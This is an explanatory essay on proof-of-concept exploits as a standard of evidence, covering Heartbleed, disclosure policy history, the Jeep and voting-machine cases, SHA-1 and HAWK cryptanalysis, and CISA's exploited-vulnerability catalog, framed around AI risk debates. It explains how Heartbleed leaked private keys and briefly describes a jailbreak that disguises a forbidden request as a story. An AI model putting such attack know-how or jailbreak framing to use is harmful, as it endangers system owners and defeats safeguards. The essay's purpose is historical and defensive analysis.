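# Proof-of-concept exploits as a standard of evidence in computer security and in debates on AI risk

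## What does a proof-of-concept exploit prove?

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a computer system has a flaw and that someone can trigger it. Security researchers build these exploits to convince a program's maker that it needs fixing, and makers usually accept one as sufficient reason, even if no one has attacked a customer yet. But in debates about the dangers of AI, especially about whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, people often respond to a demonstration by asking for evidence of real-world harm.

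Suppose an online shop shows each order at a web address that ends in the order number, and anyone who changes the number can see a stranger's order. The shop has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as a script that steps through the order numbers and saves names and addresses. A *proof of concept* (PoC) can do much less. For example, a researcher could open two accounts of her own, change one digit in the address, and read the second account's order from the first. A *working exploit* reliably achieves an attacker's aim against a realistic target. The script would qualify if it could retrieve the customer list from the live shop every time, despite the shop's traffic limits.

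A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, here a line that checks whether the order belongs to the person asking for it. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the shop's programmers do not know of it and so have no patch. An *observed attack*, or incident, is reliable evidence that someone used a vulnerability or tool against a real victim, such as logs of one visitor downloading ten thousand orders overnight.

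In the AI debate, *uplift* is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 5 in 100 untrained people could complete a dangerous procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 could with both a search engine and a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift would be ten percentage points. A *safeguard bypass*, or jailbreak, is a way of getting an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story.

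### One success against "this cannot be done"

Calling a system secure means claiming that no possible input will make it produce a forbidden result. For example, the claim "No customer can see another's order" covers every web address that anyone might type. A single input that produces the forbidden result refutes the claim, regardless of who might attack or how often. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, because some input always remains untried.

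*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) compares exploits to mathematical proofs. It treats an exploit as a program for a "weird machine", the unintended computer formed by a target's bugs and features. Running the exploit is then a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation supposedly beyond it, because the target performs it. Peers check exploits and study them for tricks, as mathematicians do with proofs, but anyone with the same version of the software can also repeat the demonstration by running the exploit, so its author's reputation hardly matters.

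The Good Times hoax was a chain email warning of disaster for anyone who read a certain message. Experts dismissed it, and they were right about the email programs they had in mind, which plain text could not hijack. A few years later, email programs began to handle messages with executable content, and "do not open mail from strangers" became sensible advice.

A PoC doesn't establish how reliably an exploit works. Bratus and colleagues count inputs as exploits even if they work only with some given probability. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weak exploit is therefore nearly as good as a strong one if the attacker can keep retrying unnoticed, but if a failed try crashes the target or sets off an alarm, the chance of success is only *p*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring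 LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that an attacker may get only one attempt, which is why stability matters so much in exploits that people buy and sell. They also say that a PoC indicates that a bug is "reproducible or reachable", and that causing harm with the bug is a further step. A PoC also doesn't show whether anybody wants to attack, or already has.

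Evidence of a vulnerability comes in levels. The weakest is a suspected flaw, where somebody reads the code and finds a place that looks wrong. Stronger evidence is a crash or other misbehavior that a second person can reproduce with a known input. Most PoCs are at this level. A working exploit is stronger still, but it can take many more steps to achieve. ExploitBench, a test of AI models that Cheng and colleagues describe, divides the path from triggering a bug in a browser's JavaScript engine to running any code the attacker chooses into 16 separate capabilities. It checks the lower ones by comparing the vulnerable program with the patched one, and the higher ones by rerunning the exploit with the program's memory rearranged at random, so that an exploit can't pass by a lucky guess about a memory location.

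The top rung, an observed attack, is a different sort of evidence because it comes from victims and their logs, and laboratory work can't supply it. It doesn't always come last, since a zero-day attack may be how everyone but the attacker first learns of the flaw.

### Heartbleed

The Heartbleed bug of 2014 went through every rung in public in about a week. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL's "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message, which the other computer sends back. Each request includes a payload and its stated length. The code used the stated length without checking it against the length of the data that had arrived. An attacker could send almost nothing, state a length of 65,535 bytes, the most the two-byte length field allowed, and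 receive about 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the request in the server's memory. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked.

OpenSSL (2014) announced the "missing bounds check" on April 7 and released a corrected version of the library. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular had been vulnerable.

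The easiest way to show the Heartbleed bug was to point to the missing length check, which was plain to anyone who read the right few lines of code. Testing a live server was almost as easy. To find vulnerable servers, Durumeric and colleagues sent heartbeat requests with a stated length of zero, which a correct server discards. A vulnerable server replied with a little random padding, which proved that it lacked the check without leaking data or crashing it.

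Asking for the full 64 kilobytes produced real secrets. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, published a sample in *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) that contained parts of other visitors' recent requests. Such requests can hold passwords and the cookies that keep a user logged in. People argued that week about whether an attacker could also get a site's private key, the secret number the site uses to prove its identity. If so, besides patching, every affected site would have to get a new key and certificate (the public document that links the key to the site) and revoke the old ones.

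Codenomicon, a security company that had found the bug independently of Google, reported on its website *The Heartbleed Bug* that it had attacked its own servers from outside and stolen their keys. It gave no method there that a doubter could rerun. On April 9, Errata Security's *Why heartbleed doesn't leak the private key [retracted]* (2014) argued that servers never free the memory that holds the key, so the key could never turn up in a leaked buffer. The author had misread the code, and later added "I got this completely wrong!" above the post.

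Cloudflare's doubt was better founded. Its engineers correctly saw from the code that the bug only lets an attacker read upward in memory from the request. Their web server, nginx, loads its key at startup, which puts the key low in memory. They modified nginx to print the locations of the key and each request, and no request was ever stored below the key. They also searched gigabytes of leaked memory and found no private key. On April 11 Cloudflare concluded that stealing a key was very hard at the least and "may in fact be impossible". It also set up a vulnerable server and invited anyone to prove it wrong.

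The first valid submission took roughly nine hours, arriving at 16:22 Pacific time the same day, according to Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*. It came from Fedor Indutny, a software engineer who had sent at least 2.5 million requests. He recalled in *Cracking Cloudflare's heartbleed challenge* that he had been busy and planned to start a couple of hours late. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's National Cyber Security Centre succeeded 50 minutes after him, with about 100,000 requests, and two more people succeeded the next morning. The server received more than 75 million Heartbleed requests over five days, and Cloudflare eventually listed 14 winners in *The Heartbleed Aftermath*.

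Most of them used a method that needs little mathematics. The site's public key contains a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and anyone who learns either prime can work out the private key. Each prime was 128 bytes long, so they read every run of 128 consecutive bytes in the leaked memory as a number and tried dividing *n* by it. Any number greater than 1 that divided *n* without remainder had to be *p* or *q*. Since *n* is public, a skeptic can check the answer with one division.

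What had Cloudflare missed? The key did sit where its engineers had found it. But a server calculates with its key whenever a visitor connects, and OpenSSL left remnants of those calculations higher up in memory, within reach. The more visitors, the more remnants. Cloudflare's own test machine had carried very little ordinary traffic, while the challenge server was busy all day. The engineers' failure to find a key was an honest result about an unrepresentative machine. (There had also been a reboot at 3:08, which Sullivan thought might have helped expose the key.)

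In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*, Rubin Xu, a Cambridge doctoral student and the third winner, traced one of the leaks to OpenSSL's failure to wipe the old buffer when it moved a growing number into a larger one. Matthew Arcus then pointed out that releasing a buffer overwrites its first 16 bytes, so this leak could explain the partial primes that Xu had used but not the complete ones that others had found. The complete primes came from a different, long-lived copy. Xu's explanation was incomplete, but this didn't change the result, because the winners had the key.

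Xu's figures also show that the attack did not need to be reliable on each attempt. He used a technique that rebuilds a prime from about 60 percent of its bytes, and found 242 usable remnants in 10,000 replies. If those were spread evenly and independently, a single reply had a 2.4 percent chance of containing one, and 50 replies had a chance of about 70 percent. Cloudflare reported that the first 50 replies were enough on the challenge server. The company now estimated that a dedicated attacker could take a key from a vulnerable server within two hours.

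Before anyone won, Cloudflare had already started replacing its customers' certificates as a precaution, working in stages to avoid overloading the companies that issue them. After the first success, it sped up and advised everyone else to replace and revoke their certificates too. It eventually revoked more than 100,000, according to Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited*. Browsers download lists of revoked certificates, and the list from Cloudflare's main certificate supplier grew from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) estimated that the extra bandwidth cost about $400,000 a month.

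Durumeric and colleagues found that only about 10 percent of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement replaced their certificates within a month, although 73 percent of vulnerable hosts installed the patch in that time. They suspected that owners thought the theft of their own key was too uncertain to justify the effort. The same public demonstration was available to all of them, but it persuaded far more owners to install the patch than to take the harder step of replacing certificates.

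### The first thefts

*Attackers Exploit the Heartbleed OpenSSL Vulnerability to Circumvent Multi-factor Authentication on VPNs* (Glyer and DiGiamo, 2014) describes an intrusion that began on April 8, the day after Heartbleed was announced, while specialists were still arguing about private keys. The attacker used a simpler method that didn't involve a private key, reading login tokens from the memory of a company's remote-access device and taking over the sessions of employees who had already signed in. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant could prove this because the company had installed detection rules for Heartbleed, which raised more than 17,000 alerts, and because its logs showed sessions switching back and forth within seconds between an employee's IP address and a distant one.

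The Canada Revenue Agency was another early victim. It notified the country's privacy regulator on April 11, the day of the Cloudflare challenge. Three days later, Bernier (2014) confirmed in *Statement from the Interim Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding Heartbleed* that hackers had compromised the personal information of about 900 taxpayers. According to VOA, the agency said that someone had removed their social insurance numbers over a six-hour period.

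It is harder to tell whether anyone had used the bug earlier. It had been in released software for two years, and exploiting it left nothing unusual in a server's ordinary logs. Codenomicon's answer on *The Heartbleed Bug* was "We don't know." The digital-rights group EFF looked into two reports of attacks from before the announcement and judged one a possible false positive and the other more troubling. Durumeric and colleagues had better evidence, stored recordings of the traffic on four networks. They found no attempt before the announcement and the first one 21 hours and 29 minutes after it. This is good evidence against widespread scanning during the recorded periods, but weak evidence about whether a careful attacker had gone after a few chosen targets. Of the 5,948 later attempts they recorded, 3,964 came from a single service that let people test servers for the flaw, so the total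 is not a count of attacks.

OpenSSL's developers released their patch before anyone had confirmed a victim. Had they waited for one, they might never have got that evidence. Why do people who debate AI and biological weapons so often ask for more than a demonstration? An AI model that can write exploits is a possible danger from AI, but its demonstrations are ordinary computer security. Which field's standard of evidence should apply to it?

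## How did a demonstration become enough in computer security?

Software makers did not always treat a demonstration as a reason to fix a flaw. In the early 1990s, a person who found one usually reported it privately, either to the maker or to CERT, a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University that opened in 1988. CERT checked the report, alerted the maker, and published an advisory only once a fix existed. The cryptographer Schneier (2001), writing later in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, thought this gave makers no reason to hurry, because they lost nothing by ignoring a report. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some companies threatened researchers who wanted to publish their findings.

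Other reports went better. In Microsoft's *Before We Had MSRC* (2009), a researcher recalls emailing flaws to a contact known only as "Jim at Microsoft". Each flaw "would just get fixed", sometimes within a week or two. This is one person's memory on Microsoft's own blog, but it suggests that a private report could be enough when the two sides trusted each other, which they often didn't.

### "Completely theoretical"

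In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws. The list had no moderator at first, so nobody trimmed posts into vague advisories before they went out, according to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of how hackers became security professionals. The first archived post was about a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied with thanks for the information "without a bunch of legal noise".

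This practice of publishing the details of flaws came to be called full disclosure. It didn't always involve exploits. Rauch (1999) was a founder of SecurityFocus, which maintained the Bugtraq mailing list. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, he said that posts more often contained workarounds and homemade patches, and that the list encouraged people to tell the maker first.

Exploits mattered most when a product's maker denied the problem. The best-known denial is "That vulnerability is completely theoretical," a line that the Boston hacker group L0pht put on its website and attributed to Microsoft. Below it the group added its own slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992." In *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, Jericho (2017) pieced the story together with help from former members, who recalled coining the slogan around 1995, backdating it to the group's founding,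 and writing an exploit to prove the company wrong. Nobody could confirm which vulnerability the quotation referred to.

A second story is better documented. Eric Allman wrote Sendmail, a program that delivered much of the internet's email. Mudge, a L0pht member whose real name is Peiter Zatko, published an exploit for Sendmail 8.7.5. A comment at the top said that Allman had told him to his face that this version had no buffer overflows. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. The comment also named the faulty function and its file. Anyone with that version could run the code to check whether Allman was right.

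Running the code didn't settle every argument. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, a tool that copied every user's scrambled password from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw" and merely showed why administrator accounts need protection. Microsoft had a point, because pwdump worked only for someone who already had administrator access. Both sides agreed on what the tool did but disagreed about whether Windows was supposed to prevent it, which an exploit can't establish.

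Schneier explained in 2001 why researchers felt they had to publish code. If they described a flaw vaguely, the maker could say that it wasn't real. If they gave the scientific details without code, the maker could call it theoretical. He gave the recent example of HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Niels Ferguson had found a flaw in it but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under a US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, and customers had no way to check.

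So skeptical software makers at first set demonstration as a higher standard for researchers. Researchers met it, and public embarrassment made it harder for makers to demand more. Goerzen and Coleman describe years of criticism of Microsoft on mailing lists and at hacker conferences. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's "highest priority", and it began hiring some of its former critics.

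### Deadlines

Full disclosure put pressure on makers, but it could also leave users exposed until a patch was ready. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. In October 2000 CERT, by then called CERT/CC, announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). ZDNet (2000) reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code. The 45-day rule remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

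Two international standards later set out the maker's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the flaw in between. Under both, the process starts with a report of a possible vulnerability and doesn't require proof that an attack has taken place.

The most influential deadline came from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, both Google's and other companies'. In its FAQ, Project Zero (2019) says that its researchers had spent over a decade letting makers set the timetable for fixes. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team therefore gave makers 90 days to release a fix. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under this deadline, and only 95, about 4.5 percent, had become public without a patch. One maker's response time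 fell by 40 percent over seven years. These figures are evidence against the old claim that fixes couldn't come faster, though they come from the team that designed the policy, and makers may have sped up for other reasons too.

Project Zero also had a rule that if a maker called a report invalid or said it wouldn't fix the flaw, the team would publish the technical details right away. A maker that believed the flaw was harmless had no reason to object to publication.

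AI models have led Project Zero and Anthropic to shorten their 90-day disclosure periods. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced on November 13 that Project Zero would cut its period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers can use similar tools. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic gave the same reason, explaining that a long private period made sense when a second person was unlikely to find the same bug, but that it is seeing more and more bugs found twice.

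Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI can't override a disclosure process that depends on people and trust. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI, which lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

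Under these policies, a maker is expected to fix a vulnerability even if no one has exploited it. An attack makes the fix more urgent, so both Google and Anthropic shorten the deadline to seven days when someone is already exploiting the vulnerability.

### From report to fix

A PoC lets the people who receive a report check it quickly. In the online shop from earlier, changing the number in a web address brings up a stranger's order. The researcher's report includes the two addresses she used. An employee opens them, sees the wrong order, and knows within a minute that the report is real. Without the PoC, the employee would have to read the code and work out whether the researcher had understood it. CERT/CC also does this kind of checking before it takes on a case and contacts the maker, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Silvanovich says that makers may reasonably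 treat poor-quality reports differently.

Next the shop has to decide how urgent the problem is. The PoC reads only one order, but the employee can usually infer what else an attacker could do. Software makers rarely insist on a working exploit at this stage. Project Zero says that its PoCs typically cover only one part of the exploit chain a real attack would need, and makers still fixed nearly all of the flaws on time.

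The programmers then write the patch and run the PoC again. If the stranger's order still appears, the patch has failed. If the PoC stops working, that shows only that this particular route is closed, so Schneier's claim that demonstration code is "the only way" to verify a patch is a little too strong. The programmers may have protected the order page and forgotten the page that prints invoices. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

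After release, people who run the software can use the PoC to test whether their own systems are vulnerable, write rules to detect attacks, and decide which patches to install first.

Makers also fix many flaws without any PoC. A programmer who notices a missing check, as with Heartbleed, can add it in less time than it would take to write an exploit, so it isn't worth arguing over whether an attack would succeed. In other cases, even a reproducible crash may not be enough to get a fix. Silvanovich considers it reasonable in many circumstances for makers to accept the risk of crashes that nobody can exploit.

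### Pumps, cars and voting machines

It is not very surprising that a demonstration is enough to justify a patch that takes a few hours of work. In 2015, though, demonstrations led American officials to seek much more disruptive remedies.

Hospira's Symbiq pump delivered drugs into patients' veins. Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. Newmarker (2015) identifies the researcher as Billy Rios in *FDA: Stop Using Infusion Pump Vulnerable to Hacking*. On July 31, 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible. The FDA knew of no patient harmed and no unauthorized access to the pump in any hospital, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2015).

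The advice came ten days after the Department of Homeland Security updated its own warning about the pump. Following it cost hospitals less than it might seem, because they were going to have to replace these pumps anyway, and the demonstration moved the date forward. MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* notes that Hospira had announced the Symbiq's retirement in May 2013. The FDA's notice, quoted by Security Affairs, said that the company had stopped making it "due to unrelated issues". It's hard to say whether the FDA would have given the same advice about a pump with ten years of service ahead of it and no substitute.

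Two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, used a Jeep Cherokee's internet-connected entertainment system to take control of the car remotely as it drove along a Missouri highway. They turned on the air conditioning and the radio and then shut off the engine, DW's *Jeep hack sparks recall* (2015) reported. *Wired* published the story in July.

Fiat Chrysler already had a patch, because the researchers had told the company in advance. But according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*, owners had to download it from a website or take their car to a dealer. Soon after the story came out, on July 23, the company finished installing a block in the cellular network that required no action from owners. On July 24, at the urging of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, roughly a million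 more than it had first said needed the patch. The recall mainly helped get the patch to owners, because it obliged the company to contact them.

Fiat Chrysler insisted there was no defect. It knew of no real-world hack of its vehicles and said it was acting out of "an abundance of caution", Carrier Management (2015) reported. The company also pointed out that the attack had required rare expertise, a long time writing code and, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle". This describes the research fairly but the danger less well, because once the researchers had studied a Jeep and written their code, they could use it on a moving car without touching it. NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, said the recall set "an important precedent" for how his agency and the industry would respond to such vulnerabilities.

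Virginia's WINVote touchscreen voting machines were a harder problem, because the state had no patch to offer and an election was coming. During the November 2014 election, machines in one precinct kept crashing. One theory, according to Princeton CITP's *Decertifying the worst voting machine in the US*, was that someone nearby had interfered with them by trying to download music on an iPhone, but nobody ever reproduced the interference. The State Board of Elections approved a review on November 24, and the state's IT agency tested the machines.

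The testers found that the WINVote connected to a wireless network and that its "off" setting didn't switch off the wireless hardware. The network's password was "abcde". Someone who joined the network could copy the file of votes, change it and put it back. The Department of Elections released an interim report on April 1, 2015. Election Academy's *Old Dominion+Old Machines=New Problems* (2015) describes that report and the plan to decertify the machines. The full report, the Virginia Information Technologies Agency's *Security Assessment of WINVote Voting Equipment for Department of Elections* (2015), followed on April 14, and the board banned the machines that day, with immediate effect.

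Replacing the machines was expensive. The Augusta Free Press reported that 29 localities used WINVotes, in about 20 percent of the state's precincts. They had less than two months to find replacements before the June primary, and some borrowed machines from their neighbors, according to slides from SRI International. The governor had proposed $28 million to help localities buy new voting machines, but the legislature cut it, according to NASCIO, an association of state technology officials.

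WINVote machines kept no logs that would reveal whether anyone had ever attacked them. Jeremy Epstein, the computer scientist who made the slides and wrote the Princeton post, thought an attacker could have done it from the parking lot. "If an election was hacked any time in the past, we will never know," he wrote, in a passage that Daily Kos (2015) reprinted.

In the pump and Jeep cases, the absence of known attacks was some evidence that none had happened, though the companies might not have been able to notice one. Officials acted because a successful attacker could change a drug dose, stop an engine on a highway or alter votes. Since officials acted in all of these cases, they don't show how often a regulator has seen a similar demonstration and did nothing.

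### Cryptography asks for less

Cryptographers can stop trusting a design before anyone has carried out an attack on it. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a 160-bit fingerprint. A digital signature is usually computed from the fingerprint instead of the file. If a forger can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, then a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

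Collisions must exist, because there are more files than fingerprints, so security depends on how much work it takes to find one. If there are *N* possible fingerprints and someone computes the fingerprints of *k* random files, the chance that two match is about 1 − e^(−*k*²/2*N*). This chance becomes substantial when *k* is near the square root of *N*. For SHA-1, *N* is 2¹⁶⁰, so a forger with no better method needs about 2⁸⁰ computations.

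In 2005 three Chinese cryptographers, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu, described a method for finding a SHA-1 collision, two files with the same fingerprint, in about 2⁶⁹ operations, some two thousand times fewer than brute force. They did not produce a collision, since 2⁶⁹ operations was still far too much work for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and set a deadline of 2010, which it later extended. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in January 2017. A month later, researchers at Google and at CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first collision, a pair of different PDF files.

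Cryptographers did not wait for colliding files because they state a design's security as the number of steps needed to break it, such as 2⁸⁰ steps to find a collision. A sound argument that 2⁶⁹ steps are enough refutes that claim, just as seeing one other customer's order refutes a shop's claim that orders are private. They also had reason to act early, because attacks tend to improve and computers get cheaper, while replacing an algorithm in every browser, server and smart card takes many years.

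A recent example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, and the model found one.

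The attack cut the expected work to recover a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK's designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, and small keys were much of the scheme's appeal. Anthropic shared the attack with the designers in June 2026 and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

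The withdrawal broke no products, because nobody had deployed HAWK. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) regarded the episode as an encouraging sign that the evaluation process works. Anthropic's paper included code that ran the attack, so HAWK's designers had more than a theoretical argument. But an attack on the larger versions had still only been calculated.

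Some attacks are too weak for cryptographers to act on. On the same day, Anthropic published a second result, an attack on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and the attack works on a weakened version with 7. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it still assumes that the attacker can get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted. Nobody proposed replacing AES. People rely on the full 10-round version, which the attack does not break.

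### Should researchers publish their exploits?

The most prominent critic of full disclosure was Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, objected to researchers giving everyone step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He had no objection to researchers showing a flaw to the software's maker, and he wanted them to work with the maker on a patch.

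His evidence was a year of destructive worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited vulnerabilities for which somebody had published instructions. Some used the same file names and identical exploit code, so the people who wrote the worms had evidently copied what was published. He also argued that exploits don't frighten people into installing patches, since few people had installed the patches for these flaws, which had been available for up to a year. He thought an administrator no more needs to know how an exploit works than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin.

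Schneier replied that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy would let makers go back to doing nothing about them. But he agreed that the danger rises "by orders of magnitude" once somebody writes an automatic tool, because people with no skill can then use it. He called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He defended demonstration code, but admitted that the line between it and an easy-to-use exploit isn't clear.

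The copied code is good evidence that publication helped those particular worms, but it doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without publication. Rauch had raised this difficulty two years earlier, arguing that with less disclosure, fewer machines might have been compromised, but people might not have noticed the ones that were. Attackers sometimes had an exploit for months or years before the software's maker heard of the flaw. He also offered a hopeful example, a published exploit for Microsoft's IIS web server that left millions of machines vulnerable but led to relatively few attacks. In 2001, Code Red spread through a different flaw in the same product.

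In July 2002 NGSSoftware demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that already had a patch. In January 2003 the Slammer worm used that flaw and spread faster than any worm before it. Redmond Channel Partner (2005) reported that NGSSoftware, after heavy criticism, began to withhold details for a period after each patch. Even L0pht's alumni had already moved in this direction. In 2001 Chris Wysopal, once known there as Weld Pond, helped design a plan under which companies would release only vague information for the first 30 days.

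Culp won part of the argument, since the delay after a patch became normal practice. Project Zero adopted a 30-day wait in 2021. It still published PoC code afterward, arguing that an attacker would need substantial further work to use it, and that anyone able to do that work could find another bug. Defenders could use the code to test patches and detect attacks.

AI models weaken both positions. If a model can easily do the further work, a published PoC is more useful to an unskilled attacker than Project Zero assumed. But a model can also compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed, so keeping the PoC secret protects people less than Culp hoped. Silvanovich now considers it a reasonable, if imperfect, assumption that attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch is out. Project Zero has dropped the wait, which she says can create "a false sense of secrecy",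 and will publish a fixed number of days after the report, even if the patch came out the day before. Anthropic, which was worried about the same models, announced its policy the same week. It kept its wait but shortened it from 45 days to 30.

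## When does computer security ask for observed attacks?

A software maker fixes a flaw once for all its customers, but each customer usually decides when to install the patch. A government department may run thousands of programs, and its staff can't install every patch on the day it comes out, because each one takes time to test and some break things. When they decide which to install first, evidence of an attack often counts for more than a PoC.

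On October 21, 2026, the developers of Node.js, software that many websites run on their servers, released a patch for a flaw in the code that unpacks compressed data. Malformed data could corrupt a server's memory and possibly let an attacker run code there. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets security rules for civilian federal agencies. More than two weeks after the patch came out, CISA ordered those agencies to install it by November 10 because it had confirmed that hackers were exploiting the flaw, according to Rojas (2026), in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*.

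### A list of exploited vulnerabilities

Since November 2021, CISA has published a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which journalists call the "Must Patch" list. It grew from roughly 300 entries at launch to 1,814 on December 5, 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three criteria for adding a flaw to the agency's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw must have a CVE ID, the standard public number for a known vulnerability. There must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it "in the wild", on a system whose owner had not given permission. There must also be a clear action for affected organizations to take, usually installing the maker's update.

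A PoC does not meet the second criterion. CISA excludes PoCs by name, along with security research and scanning (checking which machines have a flaw without exploiting it). It accepts that a public PoC can make an attack more likely, but says this doesn't show that one has happened or will. The same code counts as a PoC when a researcher runs it on her own server, but as exploitation when a stranger runs it on that server without permission.

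However, the attack need not succeed. CISA also counts attempts against machines that turn out not to be vulnerable, and attacks on honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. So a flaw can enter the catalog before anyone has found a real victim. In October 2026 CISA gave agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, although the extent of successful attacks was unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

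CISA is stricter about where the evidence comes from. It trusts a maker's statement that attackers are exploiting its product, but traces news stories and academic papers back to their original sources. If it isn't fully convinced, it makes an internal note and waits for more evidence, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Clarifies Criteria for Adding Vulnerabilities to ‘Must Patch’ List*. The agency says it adds a flaw to the list within 24 hours of getting good evidence.

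Jericho argues in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* that the time CISA spends investigating makes the catalog lag behind mass exploitation of some flaws. If hundreds of sensors around the world receive the same exploit, he says, at least one vulnerable machine has probably received it too, and defenders would do better to act on that assumption.

It can also be hard to tell which flaw an attacker is using. Jericho looked through reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that records attacks across the internet. One report pointed to a published exploit that covered 12 vulnerabilities, and he had to email the foundation to learn which one its sensors had detected. Another concerned a flaw in a Samsung wireless device that had no CVE ID, so the flaw couldn't have met CISA's first criterion however many people exploited it. Some attacks also leave no trace that a victim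 would notice. Heartbleed attacks, for example, left none in ordinary server logs. A flaw's absence from the catalog is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

The US government has changed how much weight it gives to observed attacks. In 2019 CISA set deadlines for fixing flaws in internet-facing federal systems based on severity, with 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for the next level down, whether or not anyone had exploited them. In 2021 CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the catalog of flaws that attackers were known to use and added deadlines for fixing them.

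In June 2026 CISA combined the two approaches. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on whether the machine can be reached over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. One reason CISA gave for the change was that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attack.

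Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new deadlines. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. Each row of the table below compares two flaws that differ only in whether they are in the catalog.

| Reachable by strangers | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
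| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
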